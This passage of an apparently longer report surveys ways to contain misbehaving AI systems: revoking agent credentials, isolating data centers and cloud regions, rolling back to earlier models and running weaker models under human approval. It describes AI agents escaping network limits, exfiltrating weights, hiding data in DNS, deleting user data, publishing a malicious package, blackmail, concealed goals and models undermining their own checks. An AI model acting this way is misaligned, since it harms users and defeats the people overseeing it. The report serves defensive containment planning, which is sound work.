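A separate draft from Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) would set up a registry of trusted agents at the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, and let the agency quickly curtail products that violate users' trust. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the draft would also have NIST identify or develop methods for giving agents credentials that are limited in scope and can be revoked in real time. Websites could then check an agent's registration before letting it in. Real-time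 revocation would address the 30-minute problem if websites checked at each request whether the agent's credentials had been revoked.

### Kill switches as products

Companies are also promoting "kill switches" for agents. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* quotes Richard Wainwright, an executive at Okta, which sells software for controlling access. He said that everyone wants a "big red button" and that he hoped the UK would consider kill switches in its planned cybersecurity law. He gave no figures for how quickly or completely such a switch works.

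Until someone publishes tests, it is safer to treat vendors' claims about these products as unproven. A button that only stops the issuing server from granting new tokens would still allow the 210,000 actions in the earlier example. A buyer could ask the vendor to show how the product handles unexpired tokens, whether it ends sessions at services the vendor doesn't manage, and how long a full revocation took in a rehearsal.

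### Scope breaches, cascades and missing identities

Revocation works best when agents have exceeded their permitted scope and have their own identities and a known set of credentials. The operator can remove the access they are misusing while still letting them do other work. It can then restore permissions one at a time, perhaps with human approval for risky actions. Revocation is much less dependable if the agents can find new ways to gain access. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had already got around the limits on their network access, so a list of the permissions OpenAI had given them would not have covered all the access they had.

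In a cascade, the owner of the shared resource is usually in the best position to act. An online marketplace where pricing agents are driving one another to absurd prices can cancel every agent's key and let people keep trading. If only one operator withdraws its agents, the others continue. However, cutting off all the agents can cause trouble if buyers or suppliers depend on them, and it doesn't reverse trades the agents have already made.

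Revoking access at the resource can limit even an escaped copy of a model. If the copy is using a stolen company login, cancelling the login locks it out of that company's systems, but it keeps running and can use any other credentials it has. A model with concealed goals can also get around revocation without a credential of its own, by persuading a person who still has access to act for it.

Shared credentials make it harder to revoke agents' access, even when the agents don't resist. Suppose 40 agents and the payroll program all use the same API key. The operator can't cancel the key to stop the agents without also stopping the payroll. The logs also record only the key, so investigators can't tell which agent did what. Similarly, if an agent works through an employee's logged-in session, the operator has to log the employee out to cut off the agent.

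Unregistered agents are worse, because the operator doesn't know to revoke them. Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office claims that most organizations can't reliably tell how many unauthorized agents are on their systems. Employees may have started them, or they may have arrived inside another company's software. If the inventory in the earlier example missed 70 of the 700 agents, those 70 would go on taking 42,000 actions an hour. After five hours they would have taken as many actions as all 700 could take before their tokens expired, and they would still be running. An operator who can't trust its list may have to cut the whole site's network connections.

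## Isolating cloud regions and data centers from the network

An operator can isolate part of a network without a complete list of its agents and their credentials. The operator chooses a group of machines and blocks every connection between them and anything outside the group, including connections used by unregistered agents. This requires a complete list of those connections. A larger group has more outside connections, and blocking them stops more unrelated work.

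Many AI systems run in the cloud, on computers rented from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. These companies group their data centers into regions. The data centers in a region are close enough together to work as a single service. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, calls its region in Northern Virginia us-east-1. AWS divides its regions into availability zones, each with one or more data centers and its own power supply, so that a fire in one zone shouldn't stop the others.

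### Five boundaries

| Boundary | What is cut | Who can cut it | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| One workload | Connections between one job's machines and everything else | The customer running the job, or the cloud company | The job itself, and the customer's other jobs |
| One customer's network | The gateways out of that customer's private network | The customer or the cloud company | Machines inside the network, and all other customers |
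| One data center | The lines entering the building | The building's operator, or the telecom companies that own the lines | Machines inside, while they have power |
| One region | All routes between the region and the outside | The cloud company, perhaps on a government's order | Machines inside, and other regions if they don't depend on this one |
| Links between countries | Submarine cables, land lines and satellite links | Telecom companies, usually on a government's order | Domestic services that need nothing from abroad |

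To isolate a workload, an engineer changes a firewall rule, which usually takes effect within seconds. On some firewalls the new rule applies only to new connections, so the engineer also has to close the existing ones. A customer's network takes longer to isolate because it may have separate gateways to the internet, the customer's offices and business partners.

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organization RAND, told USA Today that a kill switch for one data center "could be trivially easy", for example by cutting its power or blocking its internet access. But as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out, powerful AI systems run across multiple computers and systems, so cutting off one building may leave the same model working in others.

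A cloud company can stop outside traffic from reaching a whole region by withdrawing the announcements that tell other networks how to reach the region's addresses. Machines inside may still be able to send data out, although they can't receive replies, so the company also has to block outgoing traffic.

### Blocking outgoing traffic or cutting everything

An operator can also block only the connections that machines inside the boundary start. A hospital could then keep using a records system hosted there, while an agent on the same network could no longer contact a new website. But replies to permitted requests still leave the network, so an accomplice with a working login could ask the agent for stolen files and receive them that way.

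Full disconnection stops the replies too and prevents anyone outside from sending the agent instructions. It also shuts out the operator's engineers, who then need a separate management line or colleagues in the building.

A block on outgoing traffic often has exceptions, such as software updates or address lookups in the domain name system (DNS). A program can hide small amounts of data in DNS requests. An environment that is supposed to be offline may still have gaps in its isolation, as OpenAI found in September.

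Under either kind of block, the model still has its chips and electricity, so it can keep working, delete or encrypt the data it can reach, and attack other machines inside the boundary. It can also try to persuade staff who are still talking to it, or to tamper with the building's cooling controls if they are on the same network. Cutting OpenAI's research environment off from the internet would have protected Hugging Face, but the agents could have kept using their message board.

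A wide boundary can therefore be worse than a narrow one. If a cloud company isolates a whole region because of one customer's agents, it interrupts service for thousands of other customers and leaves their machines inside the boundary with the agents. The company would still have to isolate the agents' workload to protect those machines.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

An accidental disruption of AWS's us-east-1 region gives some idea of the effects of losing a region. According to AWS, it lasted about 14 and a half hours, from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19, 2025, to 2:20 p.m. the next day.

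The failure started with DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services use. Several copies of a program keep DynamoDB's DNS records up to date. One copy, running unusually late, replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set as out of date, which left the service with no address. The software could not repair this. Engineers found the cause in 50 minutes and had restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m.

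By then the fault had spread to services with no defect of their own. Customers had trouble starting containers (packaged programs) until the afternoon. At call centers that ran on Amazon Connect, callers heard busy tones or silence, and some staff could not sign in. heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that the failure also disrupted Prime video streaming and Amazon Music, and crippled the messaging service Signal for hours. AWS finished restoring the last of its Redshift databases at 4:05 a.m. on October 21, more than 28 hours after the start.

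Deliberately isolating the region would probably have done more damage than the outage did. During the outage, us-east-1 stayed connected to the internet, so customers could still reach virtual machines that were already running. After a full disconnection, those machines would keep running, but nobody outside the region could use them. A planned isolation could give essential customers time to move, but an operator trying to stop a copy of an AI from escaping may have only minutes.

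The outage also showed how hard it can be to bring a region back. The system that manages AWS's physical servers has to renew a lease, or temporary registration, with each server every few minutes. When DynamoDB returned, so many leases had lapsed that new ones expired before the system could replace the rest, and its retries added to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system, which had recovered by 5:28 a.m., three hours after DynamoDB. A region coming out of isolation could become overloaded in the same way unless the operator reconnects it in stages.

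### Management systems shared between regions

Cloud companies design their regions to be largely independent, but some management functions serve several regions from one place. For about an hour and a half during the outage, Redshift customers in every AWS region could not run queries with one common type of login because Redshift was looking up user groups in Virginia, which AWS calls a defect. Some customers also had trouble signing in to the management console for other regions. If a cloud company cut off Virginia to contain a model, it might lock out administrators in other regions, including those trying to contain the same model there.

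The isolated region can also lose systems it needs. When the leases lapsed in October, virtual machines kept running, but AWS's management system couldn't process changes such as a shutdown or reboot until it had renewed the server's lease. In a containment emergency, a model could keep running on machines that the operator can no longer switch off remotely. Some of AWS's internal tools had also failed, and engineers had to repair them before they could make further progress. An operator planning to isolate a region therefore needs a shutdown method, such as staff who can cut the power, that doesn't depend on anything outside the region.

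Leaving the management connection open keeps the operator in control, but an agent with an administrator's credentials could use it to escape by starting machines in another region. The operator could instead leave open one connection that accepts commands only from a few named people.

A country that cuts its international links could face the same problem on a larger scale. In a June 2026 debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the British MP Chi Onwurah cited the UK competition regulator's estimate that AWS and Microsoft account for 70% to 80% of the public cloud market. Both companies have data centers in the UK, but the October outage suggests that a service running on British machines can still depend on a login check in Virginia.

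### Automatic failover

Failover software moves work to another site when the first one stops responding. It generally can't distinguish a deliberately isolated site from a failed one. If an operator cuts off a misbehaving AI service in Virginia, the software may start the service in Oregon with the same weights and instructions, and perhaps the same unfinished tasks. Slowing a site can also trigger failover, as in the Ashburn power trial.

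The operator therefore has to turn off failover for the dangerous workload, and block new copies of it in other regions, before cutting the connection. In October, AWS's engineers had to disable automatic failover for the network load balancers, which distribute incoming requests, because faulty health checks were taking working equipment out of service. They did this at 9:36 a.m., almost three hours after their monitoring had detected the problem. An operator that has to look for the right setting during an emergency could easily lose as much time.

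Some failover involves data rather than programs. Customers who kept copies of a DynamoDB table in several regions could still use the copies outside Virginia, though changes were delayed in passing between regions. Once AWS restored the addresses, all the copies were up to date within seven minutes. This copying helped customers after an accident, but after an attack it could spread false or damaged records from the isolated region as soon as the region reconnects. The operator should stop the copying before reconnecting the region, then inspect the changes.

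InfoQ (2025) reports that the outage set off a discussion about running services in several regions. Customers who do this lose less when a cloud company isolates one region, but a dangerous workload set up the same way can run in more places.

### Private links

A data center that has been cut off from the public internet may still have other connections. Large technology companies link their sites through their own fiber networks, and some own undersea cables. Customers rent private lines from their offices to the cloud. A site may also have a backup link by satellite or mobile network, or a separate line for the firm that maintains its equipment.

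The operator needs to map these links before an emergency and test the map by cutting the links, then trying to reach the outside network from inside. OpenAI ran a test of this kind in September, in which agents looked for ways out.

### The UK amendment

The owner of a data center may be reluctant to use its own kill switch. Vermeer told USA Today that shutting off one data center stops all the work in it, which exposes the company to liability and angry customers. He thinks using the switch would be irrational for people who bear no liability for leaving it alone. A legal power to order the shutdown would partly solve this.

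In the UK, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed such a power as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The campaign group ControlAI says in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that it worked with him on the proposal. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would allow regulations that let a minister direct the shutdown of data centers, or only of AI systems running in them. The second option is a graded measure because the data center's other work could continue. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had contributed to a security or operational failure in important networks, and that the failure posed a catastrophic risk.

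The amendment doesn't mention disconnecting a data center from the network, but it would let the minister take "any other action necessary to control the risk", which could cover isolation. The minister could use this power only on a reasonable belief that an operator has broken the amendment's rules on preparation, or may be about to. Those rules would require operators to install the equipment needed for a shutdown and to hold regular exercises. If an operator had followed them all, the amendment would give the minister an explicit power to shut its data center down but not to isolate it. Isolation might still be possible under Part 4 of the bill, which lets ministers issue national security directions, as a minister explained in a February debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026).

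The amendment was before the House of Commons on June 16, 2026, but the bill went to the House of Lords without it. Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron then proposed a revised version, which covers any AI system deployed on a substantial scale, whether or not it runs in a data center. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows that this version was still a proposal on August 21, listed for the bill's committee stage in the Lords.

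### Before a copy escapes

Isolation is most valuable when a thief, or the model itself, is about to send a copy of the model's weights out of the data center. At 10 gigabits per second, one terabyte of weights (8,000 gigabits) takes 800 seconds to transfer, or about 13 minutes. If the operator cuts the connection after five minutes, less than 40% of the file has been sent, and an incomplete set of weights generally won't run.

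Limiting outgoing traffic in advance gives the operator more time to isolate the site. At 100 megabits per second, copying one terabyte of model weights takes about 22 hours. Servers that answer questions in text send out little data compared with the size of the weights, so a fairly low limit might hardly affect their users. The limit has to apply to the total traffic across all routes out of the site, or the sender can split the file among them.

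An agent's harness is much harder to stop in transit than the model's weights. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that a harness can be as short as 20 to 30 lines of code. A file that small can be sent out in a fraction of a second, and the harness can then connect to a different model elsewhere. Isolation in the fifth minute would keep the weights from getting out, but the harness would already have left.

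A narrow boundary can also be imposed faster. An engineer who suspects a transfer can isolate one workload on weak evidence, because a false alarm interrupts only that job. Few managers would cut off a region on the same evidence, and the transfer might be over by the time they had better evidence. The risk of false alarms also makes an automatic rule harder to justify for a region than for a single workload.

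Isolating a site does much less once a working copy of the AI exists elsewhere. It stops the site from sending more copies or coordinating with the outside copy, but the outside copy keeps running. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained AI might also have left dormant clones on scattered devices. These could start up when the operator lifts the isolation. Of three severity classes, Gruetzemacher places targeted isolation in the lowest and network segmentation in the next.

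Isolation is more dependable against a cascade. If trading agents in 20 data centers are driving up one another's prices, cutting the links between the sites can break the loop while every agent keeps running, as long as the agents have no other way to affect the same market.

### A worldwide network shutdown

Nguyen told USA Today that the only way to guarantee that a kill switch works is to shut down the whole internet. Vermeer's research for RAND suggests that even this would not guarantee it. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and threatens an imminent catastrophe. It examines three responses that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, specialized AI tools that hunt the rogue system or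 compete with it for computing power, and a shutdown of the internet.

He considers the pulses highly unattractive in all but the most extreme circumstances. Buildings would shield many of the computers, the damage to power grids could be enormous, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack. Where the targets are known, he suggests cutting power to a group of data centers or a region instead. He thinks the AI tools are more likely to work, but they don't exist yet and could get out of control.

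Vermeer examines three methods of shutting down the internet. The first uses the border gateway protocol, through which networks announce to one another which addresses they can reach. If all the large backbone companies withdrew their announcements at once, almost the entire internet would become unreachable. But the US government would need control of nearly all these companies, most of which are probably based abroad. Monitoring systems would also detect the change and might automatically reverse it. A capable AI might set up its own routes through smaller networks.

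Vermeer thinks an attack on DNS might be more practical. Twelve organizations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system. Nine of these organizations are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Many other computers keep temporary copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. An AI could avoid the problem by storing the numerical addresses it needs.

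The last method is to disconnect equipment physically. There are more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 active or planned submarine cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchange points and certain groups of cables would disrupt most internet traffic. Some of the remaining traffic would continue over satellites and private links. He cites an estimate that 50% to 70% of all internet traffic in 2016 passed through data centers in Loudoun County, in Northern Virginia, where us-east-1 is also located. Cutting connections there could affect people who have never used an American cloud service.

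All three methods would at best contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it from infected machines without using the internet to coordinate. Meanwhile the shutdown would disrupt banking, public safety and the control systems of essential infrastructure. Experience with national shutdowns suggests that it would also be incomplete, because citizens have a range of ways to get around government internet blocks (Carnegie Endowment, 2022).

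Vermeer's assessment comes from reasoning about how these networks are built, since nobody can test a global shutdown. Gruetzemacher, who reaches similar conclusions about containment, reviewed Vermeer's paper, so the two assessments are not fully independent. The paper deliberately leaves out local measures such as network segmentation. Its pessimistic conclusions therefore apply to an AI that has already spread, not to isolating a data center before a copy gets out.

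Vermeer recommends planning with other countries and companies before a crisis, so that they could respond together at the local, regional and national levels. They would have to agree in advance which links each would cut and how to stay in contact once those links were down.

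## Rolling back to an earlier model

A rollback replaces a faulty model with an earlier version, so customers keep most of the service they had. Isolation, by contrast, leaves the faulty model running behind a barrier. A rollback works best when a single release introduced the defect. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after an update had made it flatter users.

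### From stored weights to live service

The operator needs a complete copy of the earlier version, and the weights are only part of it. Lonkar (2026) points out in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* that an agent's behavior also depends on its prompts, memory, tools, workflows and routing rules. An operator who restores last month's weights but keeps this month's instructions and tools gets a combination that nobody has tested. It is safer to store each release with the software and settings it ran on. *Rethinking Autonomy* (2025) recommends saving a snapshot of the training data as well. The old version can run without the data, but investigators may need it to find the source of a fault.

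The operator then loads the old weights onto servers, checks the model's answers and sets the routing software to send requests there. If the old version is still running beside the new one, the operator only has to redirect the requests. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes this setup for guardrails, the filters around a language model, with a central router that can return customers to the previous version instantly. Keeping an old version of a large model running could mean paying for a second set of chips that mostly sits idle.

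Without a second set, the operator has to swap the versions in batches. Suppose 5% of the chips are spare, and it takes 30 minutes to load the old version onto them, test it and move 5% of the traffic. That frees another 5% of the chips for the next batch, and the swap takes 20 rounds, or 10 hours. If b is the time per batch and s is the spare share of the chips, the total time is

T = b/s

If a quarter of the chips are spare, the same rollback takes two hours. In the 10-hour case, about half of all requests during the swap still reach the faulty version, which therefore handles as many requests as it would in a little over five hours of normal service. An older model may also need more chips per request than its successor, which would reduce the service's capacity after the rollback and make some users wait.

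### Pinned versions and retired models

Businesses that build on a model can often pin a dated version, so that an update doesn't unexpectedly change their product. A customer who pinned a version from before the fault is unaffected. One who pinned the faulty version keeps it until the operator disables it or points its name to different weights, which leaves the customer's software running on a model nobody tested it with. O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to include a clause that covers the developer when it makes such a change. They also want safety-critical customers to have an agreed fallback, which could be the previous model, ordinary software or human staff.

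Other customers may depend on functions that the older model lacks. It may accept only shorter documents, or may not have been trained to use the format of a new tool. Newer models can also lack functions that older ones have. The Decoder reports that OpenAI removed Canvas, a side panel for editing text and code, from two GPT-5.5 models, while paying users could still use it through older models.

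Those older models were also due to be retired. OpenAI set a sunset period in ChatGPT of 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for its reasoning model o3. When GPT-5.5 Instant became the default, Quartz (2026) reported that paying subscribers could keep GPT-5.3 for only three more months. Retiring a model from a product doesn't delete its weights, but the company reassigns the chips that ran it and has less reason to maintain its software. Engineers may need days to revive such a model in an emergency. To use rollback as an emergency measure, a company has to keep at least one earlier version in working order and rehearse the switch.

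### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) recalls that users posted screenshots of the chatbot praising whatever they wrote, and that one Reddit user said ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medication.

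Staff monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they were sure something was wrong. Late that night they quickly reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. They started the full rollback on Monday, and it took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back first, and that paid subscribers were still waiting when chief executive Sam Altman announced this on Tuesday. The episode lasted about five days from the first release to the end of the rollback, and detecting the problem took longer than rolling back the model.

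OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in a comparison with the old model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty, so OpenAI had only the testers' impressions to weigh against the favorable results, and it released the update.

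The likely cause was a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It has since promised to block launches over behavior problems even when the metrics look good.

The comparison with a small group of users resembled a canary release, in which a company tries a new version on a small share of its traffic before full release. *AI Application Operations* (2026) describes how measurements from such a trial can determine whether the company rolls out the new version or goes back to the old one. The GPT-4o trial favored the faulty version because users' approval was part of the problem. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that canary releases are standard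 for ordinary software, but that researchers have done little formal study of them for models whose incoming data keeps changing.

### When the fault entered

The GPT-4o rollback worked because the last update had introduced the flattery. Whether a rollback fixes a fault depends mainly on when the fault began, and a fault can be much older than the version in which people first notice it.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless example across several releases. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. The company investigated but wasn't alarmed. Use of the word grew further with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, one of the styles users could choose, tended to favor answers mentioning goblins and gremlins. The Nerdy style produced only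 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of the mentions of goblins.

The habit also spread to answers in other styles, probably in part because OpenAI reused the model's outputs as training examples. The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4. Going back one version would therefore have only reduced the habit. Removing it would have required a model from before GPT-5.1, or possibly an even earlier one, since OpenAI suspects the habit began sooner. OpenAI retired the Nerdy style about four months after it first investigated, so a company that kept old models for only three months might no longer have had a version without the habit in service.

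The same training error can affect several models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses a mistake that exposed the model's written reasoning to the reward system in about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes. This can teach a model to write reasoning that earns a good score, which makes the reasoning a poorer guide to the model's intentions. The mistake had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so an operator who rolled back from Mythos Preview to Opus 4.6 to get more trustworthy reasoning would have found the same defect.

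A fault from pretraining can be present in even earlier versions, because developers often make several releases from one pretrained model. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) says the root cause of blackmail by Claude models acting as agents was behavior learned in pretraining and not sufficiently suppressed later. If a concealed goal arose in pretraining, every version built on the same base might have it. Testing the older version would help little, since it might hide the goal too.

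The newer model can also compromise the checks on the older one. It can't have influenced the older model's training, which finished first, but it may have written the tests, the monitoring software or the program that loads the weights. Anthropic used Mythos Preview widely for its own research, model training, security and safeguards. The risks it assessed included a model undermining safety research and a model planting backdoors in code to help later misaligned models. It judged the overall risk from Mythos Preview to be very low. An operator who suspects the newer model should still use tests written before that model was in use, and check the stored weights against a digital fingerprint kept where the model could not change it.

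The fault may also have started in the older model if that model generated training data for the newer one, as happened with the goblins. Rolling back would then return customers to the source of the fault.

### What a rollback leaves behind

A rollback restores an earlier configuration, but as Lonkar notes, some actions in the outside world can't be undone. Many of the effects that remain after a rollback are on the operator's own systems, and people have to find and repair them separately.

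Saved memory is the easiest part of a rollback to overlook. False notes from the newer model remain there, where the restored model can read them. The operator can restore the memory from before the faulty release, which loses everything useful that agents have recorded since, or quarantine the newer notes until someone has checked them.

Rolling back a model also doesn't restore files it has changed or deleted. In July 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch* relayed two reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had irreversibly deleted users' data on its own. Switching to an older model could have prevented further deletions, but users would have needed a backup to recover the data.

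Before a rollback, an agent may have created accounts and published software under them. In one of the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 found a disposable email service, registered an account with PyPI (the public repository for most Python software), and uploaded three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it. Replacing Mythos 5 with an earlier model would not have removed the package from those machines or closed the account.

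A faulty model's code is harder to remove once programmers have built on it, because deleting it may break their later work. Engineers first need to know which changes the model made, which is simple only if the company labeled each change with the model version that wrote it. Training data can be similarly hard to clean up. The model's outputs may already be in the data collected for the next release, so the fault can return months after a successful rollback.

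Finding what a model left behind can require a very large search. After its July disclosure, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs that its models had reached the internet, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. An earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four incidents.

### How far back to go

An operator could choose a version in five steps:

1. Collect the inputs that trigger the fault and run them on the stored versions, to find the newest one that doesn't show it.
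2. Look for the cause, and rule out any version that shares the suspected data, reward or training method, even if it passed the test.
3. Rule out versions with serious known security flaws, unless filters or other software can cover them.
4. Take the newest version that remains, try it on a small share of traffic together with its old software, and then move everyone.
5. If no version remains, or if the developer suspects a concealed goal and can't tell when it arose, withdraw the earlier versions too.

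The taxonomy by O'Brien and colleagues includes the last step, for cases where it is unclear whether a previous model would solve the problem.

The first step, finding the release that introduced the fault, can be quick. If there are 16 candidates and the fault persisted once it appeared, testing the middle release and then halving the remaining range identifies the right one in four rounds. Rare faults take many more samples to detect. If a fault appears in one answer in 1,000, a faulty version has a 37% chance of producing 1,000 clean answers in a row, and about a 5% chance of producing 3,000.

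An older model is less likely to have the fault, but it also lacks more of the repairs made since. The operator can keep newer filters if they work with the old weights, but loses any repairs made in the newer weights. Rolling back from Astra to GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, would restore a model that refused far fewer requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests. Attackers have also had more time to find and share ways around an older model's safeguards.

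The incidents at Anthropic show that the same problem can arise with a model's own conduct. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 break-in, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about how well these rates predict behavior outside a simulation. But if Mythos 5.1 developed an unrelated defect, going back to Mythos 5 could easily make things worse. Going back further would not clearly help either, because Opus 4.7 and an early version of Opus 4.6 were involved in other break-ins.

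Rolling back can fix one fault and restore another, even when the two versions were released three weeks apart. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model for free ChatGPT users, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae reports that the new version made more factual errors than the October 7 version on all six of OpenAI's measures, and that its score on a set of difficult health questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8. Returning to the October 7 version would restore the earlier accuracy but also the more flattering answers.

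An older model does have one safety advantage in that it can usually do less. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a rollback when people have found a way to design pathogens with a model. Safety-critical customers would keep the current version, and everyone else would move to the previous generation until the developer had fixed the problem. Anthropic believes that its models up to Opus 4.6 could not reliably hide a consistent misaligned goal across heavy use, so warning signs would have appeared. If that is right, a developer who suspects its newest model of hiding a goal has a reason to go back several versions, to a model too weak to do so, even though this would lose the repairs made since then.

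## Running on weaker models with human approval

A rollback gives customers an older model with all the permissions the newer one had. In safe mode, the operator runs a weaker model and also restricts what it can do. Its tools can read records but not change them, it can perform only a fixed list of tasks, and a person must approve each consequential action before it happens.

### A claims department in safe mode

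Suppose an insurer has 200 AI agents that handle claims. Normally they read the files, write to customers and pay small claims without asking anyone. To put them in safe mode, the insurer connects the harness to a weaker model, replaces the agents' credentials with read-only ones, and limits them to summarizing claims, drafting letters and preparing payments. When an agent wants to send a letter or pay a claim, the harness queues a proposal for a human claims handler to accept or reject. A separate program, which holds the only credentials that can send or pay, then carries out the accepted proposals.

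That program has to carry out exactly the action the handler saw. If the approval reads only "pay claim 4417", the agent could still change the amount or the recipient. The approval should include both, and it should expire after a short time in case the facts change.

The insurer also has to decide in advance which actions are consequential enough to need approval. Payments, messages to outsiders, deletions and changes to permissions are obvious candidates. If only payments above a threshold such as $500 need approval, an agent could split a $10,000 payment into 20 smaller ones, so the limit should apply to the day's total as well. Read-only access can also lead to harm. An agent that reads medical records can copy them into a letter that a tired handler approves, or into a search request that leaves the company. It should see only the records it needs for its current task.

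OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a guide for software developers, recommends a similar arrangement for agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions. The developer's software should compare each proposed tool call with the approved scope, refuse unauthorized calls and hold ambiguous or high-risk ones for a person to review. If nobody is available, the software should "fail closed", which means the action doesn't happen. This only delays a payment for the insurer, but it could lead to a death at an ambulance service, so a service like that needs staff who can do the work without the agent.

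An insurer could probably enter safe mode within minutes if it had already built the queue and the read-only credentials. Otherwise, it would have to stop its agents and then build both during the emergency.

### The Simplex design

Control engineers have a more rigorous version of this arrangement, called the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008), a dissertation supervised by the computer scientist Lui Sha, traces it to Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. A complex controller, which performs well but is too complicated to prove safe, runs the machine most of the time. Software monitors the machine and switches to a simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which the simple controller could not recover it. The Boeing 777 works this way, with a sophisticated controller that should keep the aircraft within the range its older, simpler controller can handle.

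Consider a drone flying toward a wall at 10 meters per second, with a simple controller that can only brake, at 5 meters per second squared. The distance it needs to stop is

d = v²/(2a) = 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 meters

If the switching software checks the drone ten times a second, the drone covers another meter between checks, so the software has to hand over control when the wall is still 11 meters away. Until then, the complex controller can make any maneuver at that speed, even if its designers understand the controller poorly.

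The guarantee depends on mathematical proofs. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2014) describes a version in which engineers prove that both the simple controller and the switching software behave safely under stated assumptions.

Nobody has such a proof for a language model, weak or strong. Developers test a weaker model and watch it in use, which shows how often it fails on the inputs they tried. The weaker model may obey the same malicious document as the stronger one, or share its defects from training. Most office work also has no equivalent of the stopping distance, so an operator can't calculate how many emails an agent can send before the damage is beyond repair.

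Later work on Simplex suggests a partial repair. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification of the backup controller with checks made while the system is running, so the backup can be an unproven component. The insurer's payment program could run similar checks on an AI agent. Ordinary code can check that a payment goes to a known customer, matches an open claim and stays below the daily limit, and engineers can test or even prove properties of code that short. But these checks can't establish whether the claim is genuine. The checks on physical systems work because engineers have equations for how an aircraft moves, and no such equations exist for how a customer will react to a letter.

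The dependable part of safe mode is therefore the software that enforces the permissions. The weaker model helps only because it is probably less able to get around that software.

### Routing flagged requests to weaker models

Anthropic and OpenAI already move some work to less capable models during normal operation. Anthropic's classifiers check each request and everything else the model reads. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that requests to Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 may go to Opus 4.8 if they appear to involve offensive hacking, such as writing exploits. Some requests to Opus 5.5 about biology or developing advanced language models go to Opus 5. The weaker model answers in the same conversation, under a label with its name, and stays in place until the user switches back. If users turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. Businesses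 using the API have to set up switching themselves.

The classifiers also scan web pages and files, so a user can lose access to the stronger model because of text someone else wrote. An attacker might be able to exploit this by planting alarming text where a defender's agent will read it.

Anthropic was able to release Fable 5 before it had a precise filter by routing a broad range of requests to a weaker model. At launch in June 2026, Anthropic said the safeguards sent requests to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. But according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company had deliberately blocked almost all biology requests because it thought the model could significantly help someone make a biological weapon. In August, a more precise classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and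 molecular design still go to a weaker model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional drug research.

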